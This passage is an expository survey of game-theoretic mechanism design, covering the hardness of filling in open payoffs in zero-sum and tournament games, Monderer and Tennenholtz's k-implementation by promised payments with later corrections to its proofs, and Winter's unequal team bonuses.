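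In the corresponding game, both players choose from the same actions. There are six for each variable, one for each clause, and one more called d. A variable's six actions form a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on until 6 beats 1. The designer decides how action 1 fares against action 4.

If the designer lets 1 beat 4, which corresponds to making the variable true, players who stay within the cycle use only actions 1, 3 and 5, for example in the ratio 3 : 2 : 4. These three tie with one another, so each earns 0. Action 2 gains 2 by beating action 3 but loses 3 to action 1. Action 4 gains 4 from action 5 but loses 5 to actions 1 and 3 together, and action 6 gains 3 but loses 4. All three even-numbered actions therefore lose overall, so players avoid them. If the designer lets 4 beat 1, which corresponds to making the variable false, the odd-numbered actions lose instead, and players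 use actions 2, 4 and 6 in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2.

Each clause action beats d. If a variable appears in the clause without negation, the clause action also beats that variable's action 3 and loses to its action 5. If the variable appears negated, the clause action beats its action 6 and loses to its action 2. All other pairs tie.

Suppose players give d a weight of 1 on the same scale as the ratios above. A clause action then gains 1 from d. Each variable that satisfies the clause lowers the clause action's total by 2, because the clause action gains 2 from one action and loses 4 to another. A variable that does not satisfy the clause has no effect, so one satisfying variable is enough to bring the total down to −1. If the designer's choices satisfy every clause, players avoid all the clause actions. Only those actions beat d, so players can use d.

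If some clause is unsatisfied, nothing offsets its action's gain from d. Players would switch to that action whenever their opponents used d, so no equilibrium includes d. A tie between actions 1 and 4 does not help the designer either, because actions 3 and 5 then have equal weights, as do actions 2 and 6, and their effects on every clause cancel. So d can appear in an equilibrium exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula.

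To prove that the necessary-action problem is hard, Brill and colleagues add an action that loses to d and ties with everything else. Players can use this new action exactly when they cannot use d. The new action is therefore necessary exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

Brill and colleagues proved that both problems remain equally hard when the designer may write any number from −1 to 1 in the open cells, although allowing a continuous range often makes such problems easier. Even a tiny advantage for action 1 over action 4 makes players avoid actions 2, 4 and 6, just as a full win does. The weights of actions 3 and 5 then have to be closer together, so a satisfying variable lowers a clause action's payoff by less, but players can compensate by giving d less weight. This is the paper's only hardness result for continuous ranges, and it applies to symmetric games, so it does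 not settle the question for general zero-sum games in which the designer can set each cell anywhere in a range.

### Tournament games and unfinished votes

Tournament games arise from elections. If an odd number of voters each rank all the candidates, then for every pair of candidates, a majority prefers one to the other. In the resulting game, two players each name a candidate, and the player whose candidate the majority prefers wins. This game has exactly one equilibrium. The candidates that the players name with positive probability in that equilibrium form the bipartisan set, which Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton proposed in 1993 as a way of choosing winners when no candidate beats all the others.

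Brill gives an example with three voters and four candidates, P, Q, R and S. P beats Q and R, Q beats R and S, and R beats S. The majority between P and S depends on one voter who has not yet decided. If P wins that comparison, P beats everyone and is the only member of the bipartisan set. If S wins it, the players name P, Q and S a third of the time each, so all three are in the set. P is thus a necessary winner, R cannot win, and Q and S are possible winners, even though Q is not part of the undecided comparison.

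The proof for tournament games cannot use ties, which the previous construction uses for most pairs of actions. For a formula with n variables, Brill and colleagues arrange actions into 2n + 1 groups that form a large rock-paper-scissors cycle, and each group receives the same probability. Each variable has a group of two actions, "true" and "false". The designer decides which beats the other, and the winner receives all of the group's probability.

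Each clause in this version has three conditions. If f of them are false, the clause action beats n − 2 + f of the equally likely groups and loses to the rest. Players use the action only if it beats more than half of the groups (n + ½), which happens only when f is 3 and the whole clause is therefore false. A further action, which nearly breaks even against the groups, enters the equilibrium exactly when at least one clause is false. That action is necessary if and only if nothing satisfies the formula. Reversing all its wins and losses gives the result for possible actions.

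The result also affects elections with ties. One way to handle ties is to count a candidate as a winner if the ties can be broken so that the candidate wins. *Extending Tournament Solutions* shows that finding these winners is equivalent to the possible-winner problem, so it is NP-hard for the bipartisan set.

In these elections, the open entries stand for opinions that voters have not yet expressed, and nobody chooses them. Lang explains that organisers can stop collecting votes once there is a necessary winner, if the voting rule always picks a single winner. When a group is voting on a date for a meeting, its members can free up any date that is no longer a possible winner. Similarly, a researcher who estimates payoffs by running slow simulations, and cares only about whether players will use a particular action, can stop once that action is necessary or no longer possible. However, the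 hardness results mean that checking this may itself take a long time.

An unfinished election can be filled in by completing the voters' rankings or by completing each majority comparison separately, and the two methods can give different winners. *Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with three candidates, X, Y and Z. One voter ranks them X, Y, Z and another ranks them Z, Y, X, so the third voter decides every comparison. That voter prefers X to Y but has not yet placed Z. However the voter completes the ranking, either X or Z beats both of the others, and Y cannot win. Someone filling in the two missing majority comparisons separately could let Y beat Z and Z beat X. This creates a cycle that no ranking by the third voter would produce, and it puts Y in the bipartisan set.

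### Approximate answers

A designer who cannot find the best completion might accept one guaranteed to achieve some fraction of the best result. Brill and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee any positive fraction to an optimistic designer whose payoffs are never negative.

A fast method that always achieved at least 1% of the best result would also solve the possible-action problem quickly. The optimistic designer from earlier gets 1 whenever a player uses a certain action and 0 otherwise, so this designer can get more than 0 exactly when the action is possible. Checking whether the method returned 0 would therefore show whether the action is possible. The same argument works for a guarantee of one part in a million, and a similar one applies to pessimistic designers whose payoffs are never positive.

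The proof relies on distinguishing a weight of zero on d from a very small one. In the symmetric game built from a formula, the equilibrium described above gives d a weight of 1/(9n + 1), which is about 0.1% when there are 100 variables. A method guaranteed to come within 0.01 of the best result could miss such an equilibrium and still meet its guarantee. The proof therefore does not rule out a fast method of that kind, which might be all a designer needs in practice.

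### Finding the best completion anyway

Brill and colleagues also wrote the possible-action problem for symmetric games with payoffs −1, 0 and 1 as a mixed-integer program. A solver for such a program maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Companies have long used general-purpose solvers for these programs, often with good results even on NP-hard problems.

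The program has a variable pⱼ for the probability that a player chooses action j. For each pair of actions i and j, it also has two variables that are each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if i beats j, the second is 1 if i loses to j, and both are 0 if i and j tie. The constraints fix these variables wherever the payoff is known and ensure that i beats j exactly when j loses to i.

To test for an equilibrium, the program needs the payoff of i against j multiplied by the probability of j. Where the payoff is open, this is a product of two unknowns, which a linear constraint cannot contain. Brill and colleagues introduce another variable, zᵢⱼ, to stand for the product, and give it three lower limits:

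- zᵢⱼ ≥ pⱼ − 2(1 − winᵢⱼ)
- zᵢⱼ ≥ −pⱼ − 2(1 − lossᵢⱼ)
- zᵢⱼ ≥ −2winᵢⱼ − 2lossᵢⱼ

If i beats j, winᵢⱼ is 1 and the top line requires zᵢⱼ to be at least pⱼ. The other two lines then allow anything down to −2 or lower, so they have no effect. If i loses to j, only the middle line matters, and it sets a lower limit of −pⱼ. If they tie, the bottom line sets a lower limit of 0. In each case, the limit equals the product that the program needs.

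One more constraint requires the sum of zᵢⱼ over all j to be at most 0 for every action i. No action can then earn more than 0 against the probabilities pⱼ. Because the value of a symmetric zero-sum game is always 0, this makes the probabilities an equilibrium strategy. The solver searches for the completion and equilibrium that give the desired action the highest probability. If that probability is above 0, the action is possible.

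For tournament games, the program only needs an extra condition that rules out ties. Each completion then has a single equilibrium, so minimising the action's probability also shows whether it is necessary. This does not work with ties. In the four-action game, when a loses to d, some equilibria use b and others do not, so the solver would return a minimum of 0 without settling whether b is necessary.

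Brill and colleagues tested the program on randomly generated games with n actions and either n/2 or n open entries. For each size, they measured the average time over 100 games, stopping once it exceeded ten seconds. They compared the program with a brute-force search that checked completions one by one until it found one in which the action was an equilibrium action. The program was considerably faster even at fairly small sizes. With 20 actions and 20 open entries there are about 3.5 billion completions, so brute-force search is impractical when it has to rule out all of them.

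The test covered only the possible-action problem, and the open entries were a small share of each game, since 20 actions form 190 pairs. Randomly filled matrices may also differ from the games designers face, in which payoffs tend to follow a pattern. The results show that the program is a better starting point than brute force, but they don't show how large a practical problem it can handle.

### Which cases are easy?

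An NP-hardness proof shows that, if P and NP differ, no fast method solves every game. It does not show that most games are hard, or that the hard ones resemble those a city or wildlife agency would encounter. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that P and NP could well differ even if solvers can handle the problems people care about. The games in the proofs are also unusual, because Brill and colleagues designed every row for a particular purpose.

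The number of open cells matters more than the size of the matrix. A designer with ten two-valued cells can check all 1,024 completions even if the game has hundreds of rows. The problem is also easy when every cell is open and allows −1, 0 and 1, because those three values are enough to make any cell a strict equilibrium, as Han and colleagues showed. The hard games are those in between, with too many completions to check one by one and too little freedom for the designer to impose an outcome.

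In elections, the difficulty depends on how the rule picks winners. Aziz and colleagues found fast methods for identifying possible and necessary winners under several rules that do not use equilibria. One rule picks the candidates with the most pairwise wins, and another picks the "uncovered" candidates, who beat every rival either directly or by beating someone who beats that rival. The simplest rule elects only a candidate who beats all the others, so a candidate is a possible winner if nobody has beaten them yet and a necessary winner if they have already beaten everyone. Checking whether a single candidate could be uncovered is fast, but deciding whether a given group could be exactly the set of uncovered candidates is NP-complete.

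Brill and colleagues considered general-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. If the players reach a Nash equilibrium, the possible-action problem is hard in these games even when no cell is open. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm had already shown that it is NP-complete to decide whether a fully specified two-player game has an equilibrium that uses a particular action. Offering the players money does not avoid the difficulty. Deng, Tang and Zheng proved in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* that finding the cheapest payments that secure a desired outcome is also NP-complete.

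The more informative cases are those in which a general-sum game is easy to analyse once completed, because any hardness would then come from the designer's choice. One is correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the advice. Another is a game in which one player publicly commits to a strategy before the other moves, as a security force might do with its patrols. Linear programming solves both quickly for two players when all the payoffs are set. Brill and colleagues suggested studying both cases and looking for classes of zero-sum games in which choosing the open payoffs is easy.

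## What can a designer achieve by promising payments?

A trusted designer can sometimes determine the outcome of a game by promising money, without having to pay any. Monderer and Tennenholtz show this with a congestion game in which two agents each choose a fast or a slow line and do badly if they choose the same one. The designer promises to pay agent 1 10 if both take the fast line, and to pay agent 2 10 if both take the slow one.

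| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

Agent 1 now prefers the fast line whatever agent 2 does. The fast line gives agent 1 a payoff of 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 also takes it, and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 takes the slow line. Agent 2 always prefers the slow line, which gives it 4 instead of 3 if agent 1 takes the fast line, and 12 instead of 6 if agent 1 takes the slow one. So the agents use different lines, and the designer owes nothing.

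*Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) compares such promises to insurance. An agent who chooses the fast line risks the other agent choosing it too, and the designer insures agent 1 against that risk. Much less than 10 is enough, since promises of 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 leave each of them with a single undominated strategy.

The designer in this model can add to the payoff in any cell, whereas the designer of an incompletely specified game can change only the open ones. The theory assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies. A list of promises is therefore a k-implementation of a set of outcomes if every combination of undominated strategies lies in the set and none of them makes the designer pay more than k in total. The price of the set is the smallest k for which such promises exist.

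### The price of a single outcome

Suppose the designer wants one particular outcome z, in which player i chooses the action zᵢ and the others choose z₋ᵢ. Let Uᵢ be player i's payoff before any promises. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the price of z is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)],

where xᵢ ranges over all of player i's actions. The designer works out the most that each player could gain by deviating from z alone, and adds up these gains. No term is negative, because a player can always stay with zᵢ and gain 0.

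The designer cannot pay less than this. To secure a single outcome z, the designer must make zᵢ dominate all of player i's other actions, for every player i. This requires zᵢ to be at least as good as every alternative when the others play z₋ᵢ, so the payment to player i at z has to cover the most that player i could gain by deviating. Paying for other actions would only make them more attractive. Since the players end up at z, the designer owes all of these payments.

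The designer also need not pay more. At z, the designer offers each player i exactly the gain from the best deviation as a payment for playing zᵢ. If any of the others depart from z₋ᵢ, the designer promises player i enough to make zᵢ the best action there too. These larger promises make zᵢ dominant and cost nothing because nobody departs from z. At z, a player may be indifferent between zᵢ and the best deviation, but the designer can break the tie by adding a tiny payment.

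In the congestion game, when both agents are on the fast line, each could gain 1 by leaving it, so that outcome costs the designer 2. Putting both agents on the slow line costs 8, because each could gain 4 by moving. Either outcome in which they use different lines costs nothing.

Eidenbenz and colleagues give an example in which the designer has to pay. The police arrest two robbers from Al Capone's gang. If both stay silent, each goes to prison for one year. If only one testifies, that robber goes free and the other gets four years. If both testify, each gets three. Testifying is the dominant strategy. A robber whose partner stays silent can save one year by testifying, so securing both robbers' silence costs the equivalent of two years in prison.

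Capone can do this by promising each robber compensation worth one year if both stay silent, and worth two years to a robber who stays silent while the other testifies. Both then stay silent, so he pays each of them the equivalent of one year. Their sentences fall from a total of six years to two, and after subtracting the two years' worth of payments, the gang is two years better off. Eidenbenz and colleagues call this net improvement leverage.

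The formula also works for many games with infinitely many actions, if payoffs vary continuously and each player's set of actions includes its limits. Without such conditions, a player may have no best deviation. For example, a player who can name any number below 1 and receive that amount can always get slightly more by naming a larger number.

The formula is easy to apply when a payoff matrix lists all the payoffs, but it can be difficult to apply when players choose something as complicated as a transport service. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) considers a city that wants a robotaxi company and a public transport operator to run their services in the way that is best for society. The company chooses prices, routes and the movements of empty cars, while the transport operator chooses how often trains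 or buses run. The city has to pay the sum of what each could gain by deviating alone.

In earlier work on this problem, the city searched over taxes and other policies, predicting which equilibrium the operators would reach under each one. The price formula replaces that search with three calculations, one for the best plan for society and one for each of the two operators' best deviation from it. Each calculation is still a large optimisation problem, because passengers switch between services when prices and waiting times change, and robotaxis slow one another through congestion.

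Li and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on what each operator could earn by deviating. If the model describes the operators correctly, a payment based on the upper bounds is certain to be large enough. In a case study of Manhattan, the bounds were close together, and the main source of conflict between the operators' interests and the city's changed with congestion. The study concerns a future in which centrally controlled fleets carry a substantial share of urban passengers.

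### Which outcomes are free?

Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that an outcome costs nothing if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. The price of an outcome is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is zero exactly when every term is zero, which means that no player can gain by deviating alone.

A designer who can make credible promises therefore does not have to be optimistic or pessimistic about which equilibrium the players will reach. The congestion game has two equilibria in which the agents use different lines, and the designer can secure either one. Given the promises, neither agent needs to predict which line the other will use, as it would if they had to reach the equilibrium unaided. Monderer and Tennenholtz see this as a reason to care about Nash equilibrium even if players do not naturally reach one, because equilibria are the outcomes that a trusted outsider can bring about without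 paying anything.

Credibility alone cannot secure an outcome that is not an equilibrium, even one that would be good for everyone. Both robbers would prefer silence to mutual betrayal, but Capone still has to pay them to stay silent. Later research considers payments spread over many rounds. *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition* (2023) looks for the cheapest way to move a group step by step to a target equilibrium, and *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies players who learn from experience.

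### What if the players choose at random?

The congestion game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent takes the fast line with probability 4/5. A designer who sees only which lines the agents take cannot secure this equilibrium with ordinary promises. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of its actions, so the strategy can never dominate all of those actions, whatever the designer adds to their payoffs.

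This is not a problem if the designer can see the probabilities that players use. For example, the administrator of a computer system might be able to inspect the programs that users submit, including the instructions for choosing at random. The designer can then pay for the mix as if it were a single action, and can bring about a mixed equilibrium at no cost, like any other equilibrium.

A designer who sees only the actions can make the random choices for the players. Monderer and Tennenholtz call this an implementation device. In the congestion game, the designer picks a line for each agent separately, choosing the fast one with probability 4/5, and privately recommends it to that agent. The designer also promises 10 to any agent who follows the recommendation when the other agent does not.

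An agent who expects the other to follow every recommendation gets an average of 3.6 from either line, so it has no reason to disobey. If the other agent might disobey, the promised payment makes obeying better. Suppose agent 1 is told to take the slow line, and agent 2 always takes the slow line regardless of its recommendation. Without the payment, agent 1 would get 6 on the fast line and only 2 on the slow one. But agent 2 is disobeying four times out of five, so the payment adds an average of 8 to what agent 1 gets by obeying. Obeying is therefore the dominant strategy for both agents, and since both obey, the designer pays nothing.

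Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a suitable device can secure any mixed equilibrium for free. Their proof sets the promised sum at 2M + 1, where M is at least as large as the absolute value of any payoff. This is too little in some games. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, the promised sum is 3. Suppose the designer recommends heads to the player who wants to match, and the opponent always plays tails. The opponent is disobeying half of the time, so a player who obeys collects the 3 half of the time and gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 on average, while switching to tails gives 1. A promise of 4M + 1 is always enough, and it costs no more because the designer never has to pay it.

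The same method works for every correlated equilibrium, so the designer's recommendations to the players can also depend on each other. This is useful in the congestion game, where the mixed equilibrium treats the agents equally but gives them only 3.6 each. The designer can instead recommend the fast line to one agent and the slow line to the other, tossing a coin to decide which agent gets which. The agents then never collide, and each gets 5 on average.

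### Can the designer rely on these promises?

The original promises work only if the designer can see what both agents do, because agent 1 is paid for taking the fast line only if agent 2 takes it too. A designer who could only observe each agent separately would have to pay agent 1 at least 1 for taking the fast line and agent 2 at least 4 for taking the slow one. The designer would have to make both payments every time, so the outcome that the original promises achieve for free would cost at least 5.

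The players also have to believe that the designer would pay, even though they never see anyone receive a payment. Agent 1 needs an expected payment of at least 1, so a promise of 10 works if agent 1 thinks payment is at least 10% likely. Agent 2 needs an expected payment of at least 4, so the same promise works if agent 2 thinks payment is at least 40% likely. If the designer promises only 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, both have to be certain of payment. A larger promise can therefore make up for some lack of trust, but one that the designer obviously cannot afford might increase the players' doubts.

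Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the designer is reliable and describe this reliability as the designer's only source of power. Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues (2023), in *Game Implementation*, see new uses for the theory in blockchain systems such as Ethereum, where people can create tokens that follow programmed rules. A designer could lock money into a program on such a system, so the players would no longer have to trust the designer's willingness to pay. But the designer would still need to have the money, even if nobody ever collects it, and the program would need reliable information about what the players did.

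Collusion is a more serious objection. When the designer promises 10 for each kind of collision, the agents get a total of 10 if they use different lines but 16 if both take the fast one. Agent 1 could offer agent 2 a share of the extra money to take the fast line too. The designer would then pay 10 for the collision that the promises were meant to prevent. Monderer and Tennenholtz acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work, and Eidenbenz and colleagues assume that players do not collude.

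In this game, the designer can solve the problem by lowering the promises to between 1 and 4 for agent 1 and between 4 and 6 for agent 2. The agents then cannot increase their total by colliding. Smaller promises require the agents to trust the designer more, because even at the top of these ranges agent 1 must think payment at least 25% likely and agent 2 at least 67%. Colluding also requires agent 2 to trust agent 1. Once agent 1 is on the fast line, agent 2 would get 4 from the slow line and only 3 from the fast one, so agent 2 will join agent 1 only if confident of receiving a share afterwards.

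Large promises also make accidents expensive. If each agent ends up on the wrong line 1% of the time, the designer pays about 0.2 per round on average with promises of 10, but only about 0.05 with the smallest promises that work. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention this risk and the possibility that several designers want different outcomes. The designers would then be playing a game among themselves, because each one's best promises would depend on what the others promise.

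The designer must also know the players' payoffs, although each player needs to know only their own. Errors in the designer's estimates do little harm to promises that never fall due, since the designer can add a generous margin without paying more. They matter more for payments at the desired outcome, which the designer actually has to make. If the designer's estimate of every payoff could be wrong by 1, the estimated gain from a deviation could be wrong by 2, so the designer might have to pay each player up to 2 extra to be safe. No extra payment is necessary if every deviation appears to lower the player's payoff by at least 2. The problem is much harder when players have private information that affects what the designer wants them to do.

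### Why a set can be cheaper than a single outcome

A designer who would accept any of several outcomes can sometimes pay less to ensure that one of them occurs than to secure any particular one. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a game with four acceptable outcomes, where securing any particular one costs 11 but ensuring that the players reach one of the four costs only 2. They note that the difference can be arbitrarily large.

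A variant of matching pennies shows why. As in Goeree and Holt's version, the winner gets 80 and the loser gets 40, but each player can also leave. A player who leaves gets 40 whatever the other does, and a player who stays when the other leaves gets nothing. Leaving is not dominated, because it is the best response to an opponent who leaves.

The designer can get both players to stay by promising 40 to anyone who stays when the other leaves. Staying then brings at least 40 and sometimes 80, so it dominates leaving. Both players stay, and the designer pays nothing. But if the designer wants them to choose particular sides of their coins, the designer has to pay the losing player 40 not to switch. A designer who accepts any result of the game saves this 40 by leaving the players' conflict unresolved.

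Suppose the designer marks some of each player's strategies as desired. Chen and colleagues describe when the designer can keep the players within these strategies without ever paying anything, whichever of them the players use. This is possible exactly when, for each undesired strategy, the same player has a desired one that does at least as well against every combination of the others' desired strategies. Chen and colleagues call such a set of desired strategies a promise-Nash equilibrium. If each player has only one desired strategy, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

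They suggest using this concept to study moral rules. If the desired strategies are the moral ones, the condition means that no player has a reason to switch to an immoral strategy while everyone else behaves morally.

The published theorem is false because it leaves out the requirement that every combination of desired strategies be free. A set can fail the condition and still contain a Nash equilibrium, which the designer can secure for nothing while making the players' other desired strategies dominated. This is also why finding the cheapest promises is hard. Checking the condition for one set is fast, but the designer may have to find the right one among the huge number of smaller sets that a large set contains.

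### The search for a correct hardness proof

Monderer and Tennenholtz claimed in 2004 that finding the price of a set is NP-hard. Their proof turned a logical formula into a two-player game with a set of desired outcomes. It was supposed to show that the designer could secure the set at a cost of 2 exactly when the formula could be satisfied.

Eidenbenz and colleagues found that the designer can do this even when the formula cannot be satisfied. The rule for pricing a single outcome shows what went wrong. The desired set includes outcomes in which both players name the same variable. In such an outcome, player 1 gets 2 and could get 3 by deviating, while player 2 already gets 101, the highest payoff available. The price is therefore 1 whether or not the formula can be satisfied, and the designer can stay within the budget by securing just this one outcome.

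Eidenbenz and colleagues could not repair the proof. They still conjectured that the problem was NP-hard, and they proved a related result for two players. That result concerns the average amount the designer would pay rather than the most the designer might have to pay, assuming that players who know only their own payoffs choose at random among their undominated strategies.

Deng and colleagues gave a correct proof for the original problem in 2016, using games with six players. They also proved it for two players, but only if a strategy counts as dominated when a mix of other strategies does at least as well. This changes what the designer has to pay. Suppose one action earns 2 against Left and 0 against Right, and another earns 0 against Left and 2 against Right. The designer wants to eliminate a third action that earns 1.5 against either. For one of the first two actions to dominate it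 alone, the designer has to add 1.5 to that action's lower payoff. An equal mix of the two earns 1 against either Left or Right, so adding 0.5 to each of their four payoffs is enough.

Chen and colleagues settled the remaining case in 2023 by proving that the problem is NP-hard for two players even if only single strategies count as dominating and the designer has a budget of zero. Their proof uses the exact-cover problem, which is to decide, given 3n elements and a list of three-element sets, whether some n of the sets together contain every element exactly once.

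In the corresponding game, the elements form a ring, and each element belongs to exactly three sets. Each player names an element, either alone or together with one of the sets that contain it. The designer does not want the players to name elements alone. The payoffs have three effects:

- **One set for each element.** Player 1 earns 2 by naming the same element as player 2. If player 1 also names a set, it has to match player 2's set to earn the 2. Suppose element 5 belongs to sets A, B and C, and the designer wants "5 with A" to dominate "5 alone". The designer has to promise player 1 a payment of 2 when player 2 says "5 with B" or "5 with C". That is free only if player 2 never says either.
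- **The same set for all of its elements.** Player 1 can also earn 1 when the players name different elements of the same set. Because of these payoffs, a designer with no money who uses A for element 5 has to use it for the other two elements in A as well.
- **Every element covered.** Player 2 earns 1 by naming the element that comes after player 1's in the ring. Since player 1 wants to match player 2 and player 2 wants to be one ahead, the designer cannot confine them to one part of the ring.

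Free promises therefore exist exactly when an exact cover does. The proof shows that the main difficulty is choosing which desired strategy should dominate each undesired one. It also rules out fast approximation within any fixed factor, unless P = NP. For example, a fast method that always found promises costing at most 100 times the minimum would find free promises whenever they existed, and so would solve the exact-cover problem.

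Deng and colleagues described the problem as NP-complete, which implies that it is in NP. They argued that a given list of promises can be checked quickly. But a complete proof also has to show that whenever suitable lists exist, at least one suitable list uses only numbers short enough to write down.

This gap is easy to close if only single strategies can dominate. Given which strategy should dominate which, and where it should do strictly better, the promises only have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If such a list has a solution, it has one that is short to write down. When mixed strategies can dominate too, the inequalities contain products of unknown payments and unknown probabilities, so they are no longer linear and the same reasoning does not apply.

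### Keeping every desired strategy

A designer may want to rule out the undesired strategies without ruling out any desired ones. Monderer and Tennenholtz call this exact implementation, and compare it to making as few laws as possible so that people stay as free as possible. Exact implementation looks easier than the general problem, because the designer does not have to decide which desired strategies to keep.

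Monderer and Tennenholtz presented a fast algorithm for this problem. It adds the same payment to all of a player's desired outcomes and raises that payment until every undesired strategy is dominated. Eidenbenz and colleagues found a game in which this costs 5 although 3 would be enough. This can happen when player 1 needs an extra 3 in one cell and player 2 needs an extra 2 in another. The algorithm promises both payments in every desired cell, so the designer always pays 5. If the designer instead promises each payment only where it is needed, the most expensive outcome costs 3.

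Eidenbenz and colleagues proposed a slower algorithm that tries every way of assigning each undesired strategy to a desired one that could dominate it. For each assignment, it calculates the payments cell by cell. Chen and colleagues found that this algorithm is also flawed because it does not check whether one desired strategy dominates another.

In their counterexample, two players each choose between s₁ and s₂, and each gets 1 more from s₁ whatever the other does. The designer wants player 1 to keep both strategies and player 2 to keep only s₁. The algorithm correctly returns a cost of 0, but its promises leave s₂ dominated for player 1. The designer needs a further promise, such as a payment of 2 to player 1 for choosing s₂ when player 2 also chooses s₂. Neither of player 1's strategies would then dominate the other, and the designer would never have to pay because player 2 would not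 choose s₂.

Chen and colleagues' repair applies this idea more generally. For each desired strategy, the designer picks a different combination of the other players' strategies from outside the desired set, and promises enough money to make the desired strategy the best response to that combination. No desired strategy can then dominate another, and the designer never has to pay the extra money. The repair works only if there are enough undesired combinations to give each desired strategy its own, which is true of many games but not all. In those games, the corrected algorithm finds the cheapest promises, and it is fast if there are few players and few strategies.

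Chen and colleagues proved that exact implementation is NP-hard for two players, so no algorithm can solve it quickly for every game unless P = NP. Their proof uses the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Each point corresponds to an undesired strategy, and the designer chooses its colour by choosing which desired strategy will dominate it. If two connected points have the same colour, the designer has to pay both players at once and exceeds the budget.

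### Which games are easier?

Limiting the number of strategies makes the problem easier only if the number of players is also small. Chen and colleagues proved that choosing the cheapest promises is still NP-hard when each player has two strategies and a payoff that depends on the choices of only three others. These games can have any number of players. The list of who affects whom is short, even though a full payoff matrix for 50 players would have more than a quadrillion cells.

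Deng and colleagues found a fast method for one version of the problem in supermodular games. In these games, each player can rank their actions from low to high, and raising one's own action becomes more attractive when the others raise theirs. A joint project is such a game if each person's effort makes the others' efforts more productive. The method requires each player's desired actions to be consecutive, such as levels 3 to 6 on a scale of effort, and it minimises the largest payment to any single player rather than the total.

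Two properties of supermodular games make the method fast. First, if the designer can secure a set of actions with gaps in it, filling the gaps does not increase the cost, so the designer has to consider only unbroken ranges. With two players who have ten actions each, this reduces the number of sets from about a million to at most 3,025. Second, the designer has to check each action outside the range against only one case of the others' behavior. Raising one's effort is least attractive when everyone else makes the lowest effort in the range, so if higher actions are good enough to replace one below the range in that case, they are good enough in every other case. For actions above the range, the designer checks the case in which everyone else makes the highest effort in the range.

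For other games, Deng and colleagues wrote the version that limits the largest individual payment as a mixed-integer program, similar to the one Brill and colleagues used for possible equilibrium actions. With n players, the payments in its solution add up to at most n times the smallest possible total, because the total cannot exceed n times the largest individual payment. The program can take a very long time to solve, so this bound is consistent with the result that rules out approximation by a fast method.

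In tests on randomly generated two-player games, the program took about 0.09 seconds on average when each player had 10 strategies and about 216 seconds when each had 70. A brute-force search took 580 seconds with 9 strategies each. When only single strategies could dominate, the designer paid on average 0.8% more than the true minimum across 500 games with 10 strategies per player. For these tests, Deng and colleagues gave each player a separate payment limit and minimised the sum of the two, which is closer to the original problem. The payoffs were independent random numbers, so the games are unlikely to have contained the structures that make the problem hard in the proofs, such as the ring of elements.

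## What if payments can depend on only part of what happens?

Suppose two workers are each responsible for half of a project. Working lowers a worker's payoff by 1 because it takes effort, while shirking leaves it unchanged. The project succeeds with probability 1 if both work, 0.5 if only one works, and 0.25 if neither does. A designer wants both to work and can pay them but cannot fine them.

If the designer can see what each worker does, a payment of 1 for working covers the cost of the effort. Adding a tiny amount makes working the better choice whatever the other worker does, so getting both to work costs 2 in total, as the price formula for visible actions predicts.

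Often the designer sees only whether the project succeeded. A worker who shirks while the other works then still collects a success bonus half the time. With a bonus of b, the worker gets b − 1 from working and 0.5b from shirking, so b has to be at least 2. Since the project always succeeds when both work, the designer pays at least 4 in total. The table shows the payoffs when both bonuses are 2, with worker 1's payoff first.

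| | Worker 2 works | Worker 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker 1 works** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Worker 1 shirks** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If the bonuses are raised very slightly, neither worker wants to shirk while the other works. But joint shirking is also an equilibrium, even though both workers would be better off if both worked. If worker 2 shirks, worker 1's effort raises the chance of success only from 25% to 50%, which is worth 0.5 to worker 1 but costs 1.

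### Why identical workers may get unequal pay

To rule out joint shirking, the designer has to make at least one worker willing to work alone. That worker's effort adds only 0.25 to the chance of success, so the bonus has to be 4. The other worker can then count on a colleague's effort and needs a bonus of only 2. The bonuses total 6, and two identical workers get different amounts for the same effort. Equal bonuses would have to total 8, because joint shirking remains an equilibrium at any equal bonus below 4.

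*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) proves that the cheapest scheme of this kind gives every worker a different bonus if and only if the project has increasing returns, meaning each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before. In the example, the increases are 0.25 and 0.5.

The cost rises steeply with the size of the team. Suppose each worker who shirks halves the chance of success. The designer ranks the workers and gives each a bonus large enough to make working worthwhile even if only those ranked higher do. With three workers, the bonuses are 8, 4 and 2. With ten, they run from 1,024 down to 2 and total 2,046. For the same ten workers, bonuses totalling 20 would make joint work one equilibrium among several, and 10 would be enough if the designer could see who worked.

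Tiny differences in workers' effort costs can decide who gets the largest bonus. In Winter's 2024 lecture slides on the same work, three workers have effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and the cheapest scheme pays them 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. The largest bonus is eight times its recipient's cost, so the designer saves money by giving it to the worker with the lowest cost, however small the difference.

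Winter suggests this could help explain why top managers of the same firm get very different bonuses. Pay gaps have many other causes, but the theory also makes the more specific prediction that pay will be more unequal among workers whose efforts complement each other than among workers who can replace one another.

### Divide and conquer

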